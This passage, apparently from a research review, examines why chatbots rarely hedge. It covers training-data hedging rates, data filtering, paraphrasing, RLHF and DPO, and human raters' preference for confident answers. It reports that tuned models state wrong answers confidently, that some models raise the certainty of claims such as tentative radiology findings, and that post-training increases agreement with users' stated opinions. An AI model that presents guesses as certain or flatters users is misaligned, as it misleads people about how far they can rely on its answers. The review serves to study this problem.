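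It's not clear that this explains the drop. "I'm 100% sure" and "I'm not 100% sure" differ by a word, and a model that had perfectly learned how each is used would treat them as opposites. The explanation works only if GPT-3 didn't fully distinguish the two phrases, or had seen the positive one too rarely to learn what usually follows it. The experiments also measured how models respond to markers that someone else has written. They show that models are sensitive to patterns of usage in their training text, which the copying argument requires, but not that these patterns determine how often a model hedges.

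### Rates in other kinds of text

No standard survey measures hedging across the kinds of text that models train on. The available figures come from studies that used different word lists for different purposes. Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, counted ten hedging words in abstracts from machine-learning conferences. Yao, Wei and Wang (2023), in *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing*, tracked hedges across 25 years of research articles in the journal *Science*. Their rates appear in a news report quoted in Behind the Black's *Scientists increasingly put politics over uncertainty in their research papers*. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, counted epistemic markers in scientific findings and radiology reports while studying how models rewrite them.

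| Text | What the researchers counted | Rate per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange questions | 5 hedging phrases | 0.22 |
| Stack Exchange answers | The same 5 phrases | 0.44 |
| Machine-learning abstracts before ChatGPT | 10 hedging words | 1.88 |
| Articles in *Science*, 2021 | About 50 hedging terms | 6.7 |
| Scientific findings | A lexicon of epistemic markers | 15.4 |
| Radiology findings | The same lexicon | 48.4 |

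Only rows that use the same list are comparable, so the table does not show that forums hedge less than scientific papers. Answers on Stack Exchange hedge about twice as much as questions, and radiology findings contain about three times as many markers as scientific findings. Belem and colleagues chose half of their radiology sentences because they contained a marker, which probably inflates the radiology ratio. The invented example assumes that encyclopaedias hedge far less than forums, which is reasonable, but none of these counts covers Wikipedia.

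Ulmer and colleagues applied the same list of markers to four kinds of text: 10,000 news articles, 1,000 scientific papers from arXiv, 50,000 Reddit comments and 500 books from Project Gutenberg. The markers and percentages people used varied by the kind of text. News articles used 100% especially often, frequently in quotations from people who were absolutely certain of something.

Their list is much longer than the others, but looser. It counts "will", "fact" and "evidence" as boosters, so "The bridge will close on Monday" contains one. The program converts all text to lower case before it searches, which would make it count the month of May as a hedge. This could distort a comparison between news and books, because news articles often mention dates.

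The same team then tested whether models use the markers that are common in these texts. They put questions on many academic subjects to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared how the most frequent markers ranked in each kind of text with how they ranked in the answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of markers and asks whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

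$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The values ranged from 0.33 to 0.53, so between two thirds and three quarters of the pairs, excluding ties, were in the same order. Agreement was weaker for percentages, from 0.06 to 0.47.

Ulmer and colleagues could not confirm that any of the four collections was part of the models' training data. Even if all of them were, the correlation would be weak evidence of copying. "May" is more common than "purportedly" in almost any English text, so any fluent English writing would correlate positively with all four. The measure also compares only how the markers rank by frequency. A model that used every marker a tenth as often as Reddit users do would still score a perfect 1.

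### Hedging in scientific papers over time

Hedging in papers published in *Science* fell by about 42%, from 115.8 instances per 10,000 words in 1997 to 67.4 in 2021. These figures cover only one prestigious journal. Yao and colleagues interpret the decline as scientists promoting their research by sounding less uncertain. It began long before chatbots, so chatbots can't have caused it.

Language models may have contributed to a decline in hedging in scientific papers. Jang and colleagues found that hedges in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" stayed at about 9.3 per 1,000. They argue that a change in scientific culture would have increased assertive words as well, and that the pattern fits language models removing hedges when they edit papers. But a simple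 before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from a decline that was already under way.

In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) fitted a trend in hedging across almost 640,000 preprints for the months before ChatGPT's release, then measured how much it changed afterwards. The trend became more negative in artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology, with the largest change in artificial intelligence. In medical preprints it became more positive. They do not attribute these changes to language models, and the medical result is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots generally remove hedges from the papers they edit.

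The part of a paper a model is trained on may matter more than the paper's publication date. Paywalls and copyright can leave a developer with only the abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly each section of articles from eight journals stated the main result. The discussion section made the weakest claim in six of the journals, while the sections differed little in the other two, which were from the humanities and social science. Training mostly on abstracts would therefore expose a model to the firmer version of many findings. Thelwall did not check the ratings against human readers because he wanted to know how a language model would interpret the text.

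The copying argument implies that all this should mainly affect prompts that resemble scientific papers. A question about a capital city doesn't look much like one.

### What filters and rewriting do to the mix

Developers filter web text before training on it, and a filter that keeps more of one kind of text than another changes how much hedging remains. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a well-known example, FineWeb-Edu. A Llama model rated the educational value of sample web pages, and a smaller model trained to predict those ratings then scored 15 trillion tokens of text. Filtering by score left 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the total.

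Suppose such a filter keeps half of the encyclopaedic mentions in the earlier example and a tenth of the forum mentions. Out of every 1,000 mentions, 400 encyclopaedic and 20 forum mentions survive, and seven of these 420 contain a hedge. The overall rate of hedging falls from 3.8% to 1.7%. A model trained on the filtered text would still hedge 1% of the time after an encyclopaedic prompt and 15% of the time after a forum prompt. The filter would make a difference when the prompt doesn't indicate the kind of text, because the model then falls back on the overall mix. A question with no surrounding text may be such a case.

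Real filters seem to respond to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information, and scored both versions with three filters. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a 0-to-5 scale, and scores from the other two filters rose by more. Depending on the filter, roughly 5% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. The rewritten versions scored higher in all 26 subject areas tested.

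If Wikipedia's style has fewer phrases like "I think", these filters will tend to remove hedges. But the researchers did not measure hedging, and the higher scores could come from better organisation or the removal of clutter. *SmolLM2* (2025) notes that another filtered collection, DCLM, contains more conversational text than FineWeb-Edu, and SmolLM2's developers used a mix of 40% DCLM and 60% FineWeb-Edu. The choice of filter could therefore raise or lower the rate of hedging.

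Some developers train models on rewritten web pages. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) describes an early method, in which developers had a Mistral model paraphrase web text in high-quality English "as in sentences on Wikipedia", then mixed the paraphrases with the original text in equal parts. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) uses a similar prompt and a second one that turns pages into questions and answers. These projects aim to make training more efficient, but paraphrasing can also remove words like "may" and "possibly".

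Belem and colleagues measured how often that happens. They asked five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3, to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini judged which version sounded more certain, and agreed with the average human rating better than a typical individual rater did. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrased scientific findings differed in certainty from the original. Across all the rewriting tasks, most models made sentences more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. In one case, Qwen3 turned a radiologist's tentative suggestion of lung disease into a definite cause.

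When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased radiology reports, it raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This could matter for pretraining if successive models each train on and then rewrite the previous model's output.

However, the bias depends on the model and the task. GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered the certainty of scientific findings about equally often, and Llama 3.3 lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it. Telling the models to preserve certainty made increases and decreases roughly equal in the scientific tasks, but about 40% of the rewritten sentences still changed in certainty. The experiments used everyday requests to paraphrase, not the prompts that developers use to make pretraining data, so the size of the effect in a real corpus is unknown.

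The cause of models' bias toward confident wording is unknown. Belem and colleagues tested whether models are more likely to strengthen claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful correlation. They suggest that models may have learned to write confidently from genres such as science journalism during pretraining, or that later training may have taught them to use more decisive wording.

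The most direct test of the copying argument would be to pretrain otherwise identical models on text with different amounts of hedging, but no published study appears to have done this. Comparing base models with the chatbots built from them, or tracing a model's stated confidence back to particular documents, gives only indirect evidence because neither method changes the pretraining text.

The experiment would be feasible at a small scale. *BeyondWeb* (2025) trained models on mixtures in which the share of conversational text ranged from 3.67%, its estimated share of the web, to 50%, while keeping the amount and quality of text constant. Benchmark scores rose by up to 0.9 percentage points, with little gain beyond a share of 20%. The paper reports these scores, but not how often each model hedged. Even if it did, the effect of hedging in the training text would be mixed with the effects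 of everything else that distinguishes conversation from other text. A cleaner experiment would train two models on the same documents, with phrases like "I think" removed from one copy.

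## What instruction tuning and preference training change

Chatbots rarely use markers unless someone asks for them. Before running the Marvin experiments, Zhou and colleagues gave nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families 284 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They asked each question with 49 prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries. Markers appeared in 5% of answers to the one prompt that just posed the question, 16% of answers to the eight prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 65% of answers to the 40 prompts that asked the model to express its certainty.

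When the models used markers, they used boosters more often than hedges. Averaged over all the prompts except the simplest one, 20% of answers contained a booster and 14% a hedge. (The researchers put other phrases in a middle category because readers interpreted them in very different ways.) Boosted answers were wrong 47% of the time and hedged ones 68% of the time, while random guesses would be wrong 75% of the time. So the markers carried some information, but far too little to justify relying on boosted answers 89% of the time, as Marvin's first participants did.

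The study's error rates are out of date, because its models are from 2023 and current ones get far more of these questions right. But the study also contains the best-known attempt to find the training stage at which the preference for boosters begins.

### GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 before and after tuning

Zhou and colleagues used the same prompting method on three versions of GPT-3: the base model davinci, the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003, which also had RLHF. They also compared LLaMA-2 base models with the chat versions, which had instruction tuning and RLHF. The base and instruction-tuned models used more hedges than boosters, while the models with RLHF used more boosters than hedges. The researchers concluded that RLHF introduces the preference for boosters.

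The base models' preference for hedges fits the copying argument, since answers on Stack Exchange contain about four times as many hedges as boosters. It also suggests that pretraining isn't the whole explanation, because a preference for boosters can't have come from a base model that prefers hedges.

But RLHF does not always reverse the order. In the main experiment, two of the smaller chatbots, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, used more hedges than boosters, and Claude 2 used them about equally. The comparison also covers only the balance between hedges and boosters when a prompt asks for markers. It doesn't show at which stage of training models start giving plain statements by default. That question matters more because readers treat plain statements as certain.

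Comparisons of released models can't isolate one cause. OpenAI did not publish the training data for these versions of GPT-3, so they may differ in more than the training method. The LLaMA-2 chat models had both instruction tuning and RLHF, so comparing them with base models can't separate the effects of the two. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), a study of grammar and vocabulary, compares older base models with newer tuned ones, which mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the model's age.

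Public checkpoints solve only part of this problem, because each training stage changes the prompts, the answers and often the training objective at once. For this reason, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) treats the differences between four checkpoints of OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, as observational. No one appears to have published a count of hedges at each training stage of an open model, though such a count would improve on the GPT-3 comparison.

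### Why preference training can go further than copying

Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it pushes a model towards hedging as often as the example answers do in similar contexts.

Preference training has no such target. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, set out the standard theory. Training maximises a reward r, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is a model π* that gives answer y to prompt x with probability

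$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose that adding a hedge lowers an answer's reward by Δ and changes nothing else. Then the odds of a hedged answer become

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

A model that hedges 20% of the time has 1-to-4 odds of hedging. If Δ is twice β, training multiplies those odds by 0.135, and the model then hedges 3.3% of the time. So a modest preference against hedging can remove most hedges if β is small. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method used for Olmo 3 Instruct, aims for the same result. Real training stops short of this ideal, so the formula gives the direction of the change but not its exact size.

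The formula also multiplies the existing probability, so preference training can hardly teach a habit that the model never shows. Bhalla and colleagues therefore changed both the instruction data and the preference data when they tried to give Llama 3.1 8B new habits. They started with Olmo 3's post-training data. For one version, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the instruction prompts to sound overconfident. For 5% of the preference prompts, they wrote an overconfident answer as the preferred one and a neutral answer as the rejected one.

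Training on a small amount of text written to be consistently assertive was enough to make the model sound overconfident on ordinary prompts, as judged by GPT-4.1. The same method worked for cheerfulness, formality and a habit of mentioning goblins. For goblins, the researchers altered about 5% of the training prompts, and the model mentioned goblins in half of its answers on one set of test prompts. Text that is less consistently assertive may not have as large an effect.

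Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether unaltered preference data predicts how a model will change. They broke a model's internal activations into recognisable features, such as a topic or a tone, and measured which were stronger in preferred answers than in rejected ones. These differences accounted for 90% of the variation in how features changed after DPO. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, at 58%. The study does not report results for hedges, but DPO should make them rarer if preferred answers contain fewer of them than rejected ones.

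### Markers in instruction data

Ulmer and colleagues counted markers in 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets: Aya, Tülu 3, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat. Boosters outnumbered hedges in every dataset except Tülu 3. But the researchers classed most of the markers as neutral or ambiguous in every dataset except Aya.

The word list makes these counts hard to interpret. It treats "can" as ambiguous and "should" and "must" as boosters, but all three are common in advice. "You can use a loop here" would count as ambiguous and "You should preheat the oven" as a booster, though neither sentence shows how sure the writer is. A dataset full of recipes and programming help could therefore look very assertive by this measure. The list also counts "likely", "probable" and "I believe" as boosters, while many other studies treat "I believe" as a hedge.

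The counts also compare markers only with one another, so they leave out plain statements. Suppose one dataset has a hedge in every answer and another has a hedge in one answer out of a hundred, and neither has any other markers. Hedges would make up 100% of the markers in both, but a model trained on the second would almost always give plain answers. To predict how often a tuned model hedges, researchers would need the share of uncertain claims that carry a hedge.

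### Tone inherited from other chatbots

Many example answers come from other chatbots. When a developer trains a new model (the student) on answers from an older one (the teacher), the student learns the teacher's phrasing along with its facts. This repeats the problem with the village websites. A large teacher may state a fact without hedging because it has learned it well, and a smaller student may then copy that style for its own guesses. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on answers from GPT-4.1 and also added synthetic conversations to its preference data.

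Answers from one chatbot are also more alike than answers from many people, which makes the chatbot's style easier to learn. *SCAR* (2024) describes how GPT-3.5 tended to use bullet points and the same few transitional phrases, while human answers varied more. When asked about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5 reliably suggested the standard ones, while people sometimes suggested unusual ones.

Some evidence suggests that confidence patterns also pass from teacher to student. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares several ways of training models to reason step by step. Instruction tuning made the students' reasoning follow similar, teacher-like patterns. The study suggests that this may make confidence scores for completed answers overlap, which would make them less useful for choosing between answers. But this result doesn't cover hedges. A direct test would be to train copies of one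 model on the same facts from two teachers, one that hedges when unsure and one that never does.

Inherited tone also makes it harder to find a clean base model, so *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean baseline. Comparing a newer base model with its tuned version may understate the effect of tuning.

### One style for many kinds of text

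A base model hedges more or less depending on the kind of text it is continuing. Tuning seems to weaken this sort of adjustment, although the evidence comes from features of style other than hedging.

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues gave models the first 500 or so words of thousands of human texts, from podcasts to academic papers, and asked for 500 more in the same style. The Llama 3 base models used most grammatical features at close to human rates. The tuned Llama 3 models and GPT-4o wrote in a dense, noun-heavy style, even when continuing informal speech. Tuned models used nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did.

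This study also measured hedges, but its examples are "something like" and "almost", which are approximators and don't necessarily express doubt. Generalising about tuning is also risky. GPT-4o used words such as "barely" and "nearly" more than people did, while both the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 used them less, so tuning can't be the only reason Llama 3 uses them less. Reinhart and colleagues could not identify which part of tuning changed the models' grammar, because the developers had not publicly documented the process.

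Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, had a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue stories from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and an amateur fiction site at four stages of its training. By the last stage, the model's style differed across the three sources over 90% less than the human originals did. Its topic shifts were also more even. In the *New Yorker* stories, their size varied 8% less than in human writing for the base model and 15% less after instruction tuning.

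Part of the change at instruction tuning could come from the prompt, since the base model was given only the opening of a story while the later versions were given an instruction in chat format. The prompt format doesn't explain the further narrowing after instruction tuning, because the later stages all used the same one. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) reports a similar loss of flexibility in conversation. In every open model family tested, post-training made the model adapt less to the user's informal language.

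If hedging follows the same pattern, a tuned model will hedge at a similar rate in an encyclopaedia entry and a forum thread. That rate depends on how the model was tuned. Tuning can also remove habits that people associate with chatbots. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted 28 formatting features, such as headings and bullet points, in ten essays by the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and five in the tuned version's essays.

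### Internal confidence also rises

Wording is not the only thing that changes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked base and tuned versions of several open models 22,267 trivia questions. They measured confidence as the average probability of each token in an answer (a geometric mean), and called an answer confident if this was at least 0.95. For Tülu 3, a chat model based on Llama 3.1 8B, they tested every stage:

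| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| Instruction tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

The first two columns are shares of all questions. Confident answers became about four times as common, and they became less reliable. Confident errors increased most during DPO, but the increase began with instruction tuning and continued after DPO.

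The results for another model, Zephyr, are harder to interpret. It made 186 confident errors as a base model, 13 after instruction tuning and 655 after DPO. The drop after instruction tuning probably reflects longer answers. The model often answered in full sentences at that stage, and a sentence can be phrased in many ways, which lowers the average probability of each token. Tülu 3's stages are easier to compare because its answers stayed at about three tokens throughout.

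Huang and colleagues also checked how much of the effect came from the chat format. They gave tuned models the same bare prompts that the base models had received, and counted confident errors again:

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase in confident errors for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen3 and 85% for Llama 3. Even without that format, tuned models still made at least four times as many confident errors as base models, so the changes to their weights matter, but the format seems to trigger much of the confidence. These counts don't support the study's conclusion that the weight changes explain most of the increase.

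The exact figures also need some caution, because different parts of the paper give 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the Llama 3.1 8B base model and are inconsistent about whether tuning made the models more or less accurate. But the direction of the change in confidence is the same throughout.

Sampling more answers does not reliably expose tuned models' confident errors. When Huang and colleagues resampled these errors, the models repeated the same wrong answer 68% of the time. Agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in base models, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it scored only 0.51 in tuned models. Asking the models to reply "I do not know" when unsure did not help much either. None of the five remedies the researchers tried without retraining removed more than about 8% of confident errors while preserving at least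 97% of correct answers.

This complicates the idea that tuned models hide their doubts. If training has raised a model's internal confidence in a wrong answer to 0.95, stating that answer plainly is almost perfectly faithful to that confidence, but the statement's linguistic calibration is still poor. Teaching the model to report its internal confidence would not produce the hedge that a reader needs.

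Preference training may raise a model's confidence even when the prompt doesn't ask for a fact. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for a short description of two children playing on a beach. After reinforcement learning, the model concentrated more of its probability on a few possible first words than it had after instruction tuning. There are many good ways to begin that description, so the change can't reflect better knowledge of the answer.

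*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF made models' token probabilities less well calibrated but made the percentages they stated better calibrated, according to the summary by Ulmer and colleagues. Training can affect the two differently because a stated percentage is text that the model writes, and the model predicts it separately from the tokens in its answer.

Poorly calibrated token probabilities can still be useful. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* reports that reinforcement learning gave the best confidence signal for choosing among completed reasoning attempts. This use only requires better attempts to score higher than worse ones, even if all the scores are too high.

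### How newer chatbots hedge

Tuned models can still hedge, but whether they do depends heavily on the setting. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same 250 trivia questions in nine settings. The instructions let each model use a percentage, a verbal marker or no marker. In a neutral setting, most models used either no markers or only one type. When they played a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, and often used both types. Since the questions were the same, the difference reflects the role rather than what the models knew. How well the markers matched correctness also varied drastically between settings.

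Experiments like this one prompt the model to express its confidence, so they don't measure how often it hedges by default. The Columbia Journalism Review's figure of 7.5% for ChatGPT in March 2025 is closer to what an ordinary user would see, though it comes from a single task.

Newer models still have difficulty choosing the right words, even when they don't have to estimate their own confidence. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested models, including GPT-5.4, that first had to work out the probability they were describing. When the researchers supplied the probability, the models became less sensitive to the topic, but their choice of words was still poorly calibrated.

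Open models may be an imperfect guide to how commercial developers now train theirs. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tests whether adding "right?" to a question makes a model more likely to agree. Some recent frontier models resist this pressure, but none of the four open training pipelines in the study produced such resistance at any stage. In all four, post-training made models more likely to agree with an opinion the user had stated. Commercial developers may therefore use a training step that the open recipes lack, and that step could also affect hedging.

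## What human raters reward

Whether preference training makes a model hedge more or less depends on which answers raters choose. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied a similar choice by asking whom people believe when one speaker sounds surer than another.

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed college students forecasts by two fictional financial advisers. Both were right about the same number of stocks, but one was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early account of the experiments. Price and Stone called this the confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident speaker knows more and is right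 more often.

It is often reasonable to assume that a confident person knows more. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) asked pairs of students to pick out a suspect from nine photographs. One student had a computer-made likeness that closely resembled one of the photographs, and the other's resembled none of them. They could talk, but not show each other the likenesses. Students with better evidence were more confident, and their confidence persuaded their partners. In a later experiment with geometric shapes, the effect was about as strong by instant message as face to face, so it doesn't seem to depend on tone of voice or facial expression, and a chatbot's wording could have the same effect.

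But the heuristic only works if speakers sound confident in proportion to what they know. A chatbot that states guesses and facts in the same tone doesn't meet that condition.

### When listeners learn the truth

People can also find a confident speaker less credible than an uncertain one after learning that both have made a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on courtroom witnesses, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students read a transcript with a key witness who was either absolutely sure or uncertain. They found the sure witness more credible, but when the transcript showed that the witness had got the time of a thief's departure wrong, they found the uncertain one more credible. In the other, 103 people judged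 two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. They believed the confident witness at first, but favoured the uncertain one after learning that both had made a mistake about something else that day.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people treat confidence as a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well a particular speaker's confidence matches her accuracy. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens when that evidence is missing. In their second study, 377 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from five photographs with the help of a fictional adviser. The adviser was either highly confident (about 95%) or not (about 30%), and was either right all five times or wrong all five times. Some participants learned how accurate the adviser had been after each photograph, and others never did. They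 then rated the adviser's credibility, with higher numbers meaning more credible:

| What participants learned | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser was right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| The adviser was wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Nothing | 3.54 | 3.20 |

Participants who learned nothing rated accurate and inaccurate advisers about the same. They also moved their own estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure, but only 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's.

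Confidence also made people less likely to check the advice. A third group could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph, and they bought it 1.58 times on average when the adviser was unconfident but only 0.63 times when the adviser was confident.

A rater who compares two chatbot answers and moves on to the next pair is in the same position as the participants who never learned whether the speaker was right. Raters can penalize overconfidence only if they know both that an answer sounded sure and that it was wrong. If they never learn the truth, confidence can raise an answer's rating but never lower it. Raters can avoid this by looking facts up, but that takes time, and they may be least inclined to check the answers that sound most certain.

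Raters also rarely become familiar with the model they are rating. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that advisers who make several predictions can seem more expert if they lower their average confidence and vary it more. A rater who sees one answer at a time from an unnamed model can't tell whether its confidence varies.

### Markers in preference data

If raters of chatbot answers follow the confidence heuristic, the answers they choose should contain more boosters and fewer hedges. Zhou and colleagues looked for boosters and hedges in four preference datasets: OpenAI's comparisons of WebGPT answers, its comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" conversations, and a synthetic set of instructions and answers.

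| | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | How often a text with this marker was the chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47.1% |
| Booster | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48.0% |

The last column can be calculated from the first two because every pair has one chosen and one rejected text. For hedges, the calculation is 4.47 ÷ (4.47 + 5.02).

Hedges were less common in the texts raters chose, as the heuristic predicts, but so were boosters. Zhou and colleagues had expected raters to favour boosters, and concluded instead that raters are biased against uncertainty but not towards certainty.

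In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than boosted ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. Hedges and boosters therefore did about equally badly against plain text, so the evidence that raters dislike hedges in particular comes mainly from comparing hedged texts with boosted ones. Training a model on these choices would push it towards plain statements, which is how chatbots answer by default.

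The differences are statistically significant but small. The search patterns used for the counts came from models' answers to multiple-choice questions, so they may work less well on summaries and conversations. They also count hedges that express politeness rather than doubt. The labels in the synthetic dataset may not come from human raters. The most important weakness is that the chosen and rejected texts differ in much more than their markers.

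### Assertive answers and unnoticed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of answers by adding an instruction, hidden from the raters, to the prompt. It told the model to respond either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Other instructions asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline had no extra instruction. Five models, including Llama 2 13B Chat, wrote 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

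One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5. A second group marked whether each answer contained any of seven kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex it was. The researchers then checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates, and called these the "expert" ratings. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, the shares with a factual error were:

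| Instruction to the model | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by experts | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |

Compared with the experts, the crowdworkers marked errors more than half as often in the uncertain answers, about a fifth as often in the baseline answers, and less than a tenth as often in the assertive ones. Their error counts also reversed the experts' order of accuracy, so the assertive answers looked the most accurate when the experts had found them the least accurate.

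The pattern was similar when an answer misrepresented information in the request. Crowdworkers marked this error in 8.5% of uncertain answers and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the experts found it in 14.6% and 19.3%. But crowdworkers marked factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex answers.

The expert figures are imprecise because the 300 answers were spread over five conditions. Each rate rests on about 60 answers at most, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. The experts had also proposed the hypothesis themselves, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. But these problems are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference between experts and crowdworkers on the assertive answers.

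Assertive answers also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This figure probably overstates the effect of tone, because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a good answer is more persuasive than a bad one. Hosking and colleagues say the direction of causation is unclear.

Instructing models to be assertive raised quality scores only slightly, while instructing them to be uncertain produced the lowest scores. Similarly, in the preference data, raters marked down doubt more clearly than they rewarded certainty. But the uncertain answers were often worse in substance, and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. For a prompt about how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command 52B model generated a disclaimer that it didn't know much about the subject, along with instructions for making ordinary gin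 instead. A rater could have given that answer a low score because it lacked the recipe, not because it expressed doubt.

Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same quality score. Llama 2 was trained with RLHF, while Command learned from preference scores by a different method, so the researchers treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality. The two models differ in many other ways, but the comparison still shows that an answer can score well without sounding especially assertive.

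### What raters are asked and paid to do

Raters give little weight to accuracy when they score overall quality. In an earlier part of their study, Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts and a separate group score the same texts for quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

The instructions and the pay may explain some of this. The people who scored quality were told to use whatever criteria they thought important and to imagine how happy they would be with each answer. They earned £0.30 per pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than a minute and a half reading a prompt and two answers and scoring both. The people who marked errors earned £0.60 per pair and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but at the same hourly rate they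 spent less than three minutes on each pair.

Raters paid a flat rate per task earn less per hour if they stop to check a date. Their situation resembles the costly-feedback condition of Sah and colleagues, except that raters give up time to check. In that study, participants who didn't buy feedback moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 42% of the way towards an unconfident one's. Those who bought it moved 67% and 68% of the way, respectively. Because participants chose whether to buy feedback, the buyers may have been more careful to begin with, but the result suggests that raters who check facts will be less swayed by tone.

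Asking raters to look for mistakes before they choose may give accuracy more weight. The crowdworkers who marked errors also gave overall scores, and those scores followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list of errors. But looking for mistakes doesn't make raters good at finding them. The crowdworkers marked answers to an unrelated prompt as less factual, although they were told to judge facts independently of the prompt, so a poor first impression seems to affect every other judgment.

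Raters may also disagree about what the question means. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. "It depends on your circumstances" might satisfy the first rater and annoy the third. If so, how much a dataset penalises hedges depends partly on how its developers worded the instructions. Zhou and colleagues suggest training raters to recognise their bias against uncertainty, and Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with suitable incentives. A developer could, for instance, mix in questions with known answers and pay a bonus for getting them right, so that a rater would lose money for a confident mistake.

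### Uncertainty in seven preference datasets

Zhou and colleagues searched for phrases they had chosen in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead used a program to find how two answers to the same prompt tend to differ. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using a few features from a fixed set. They used 32 features for each dataset, and about four applied to a typical pair.

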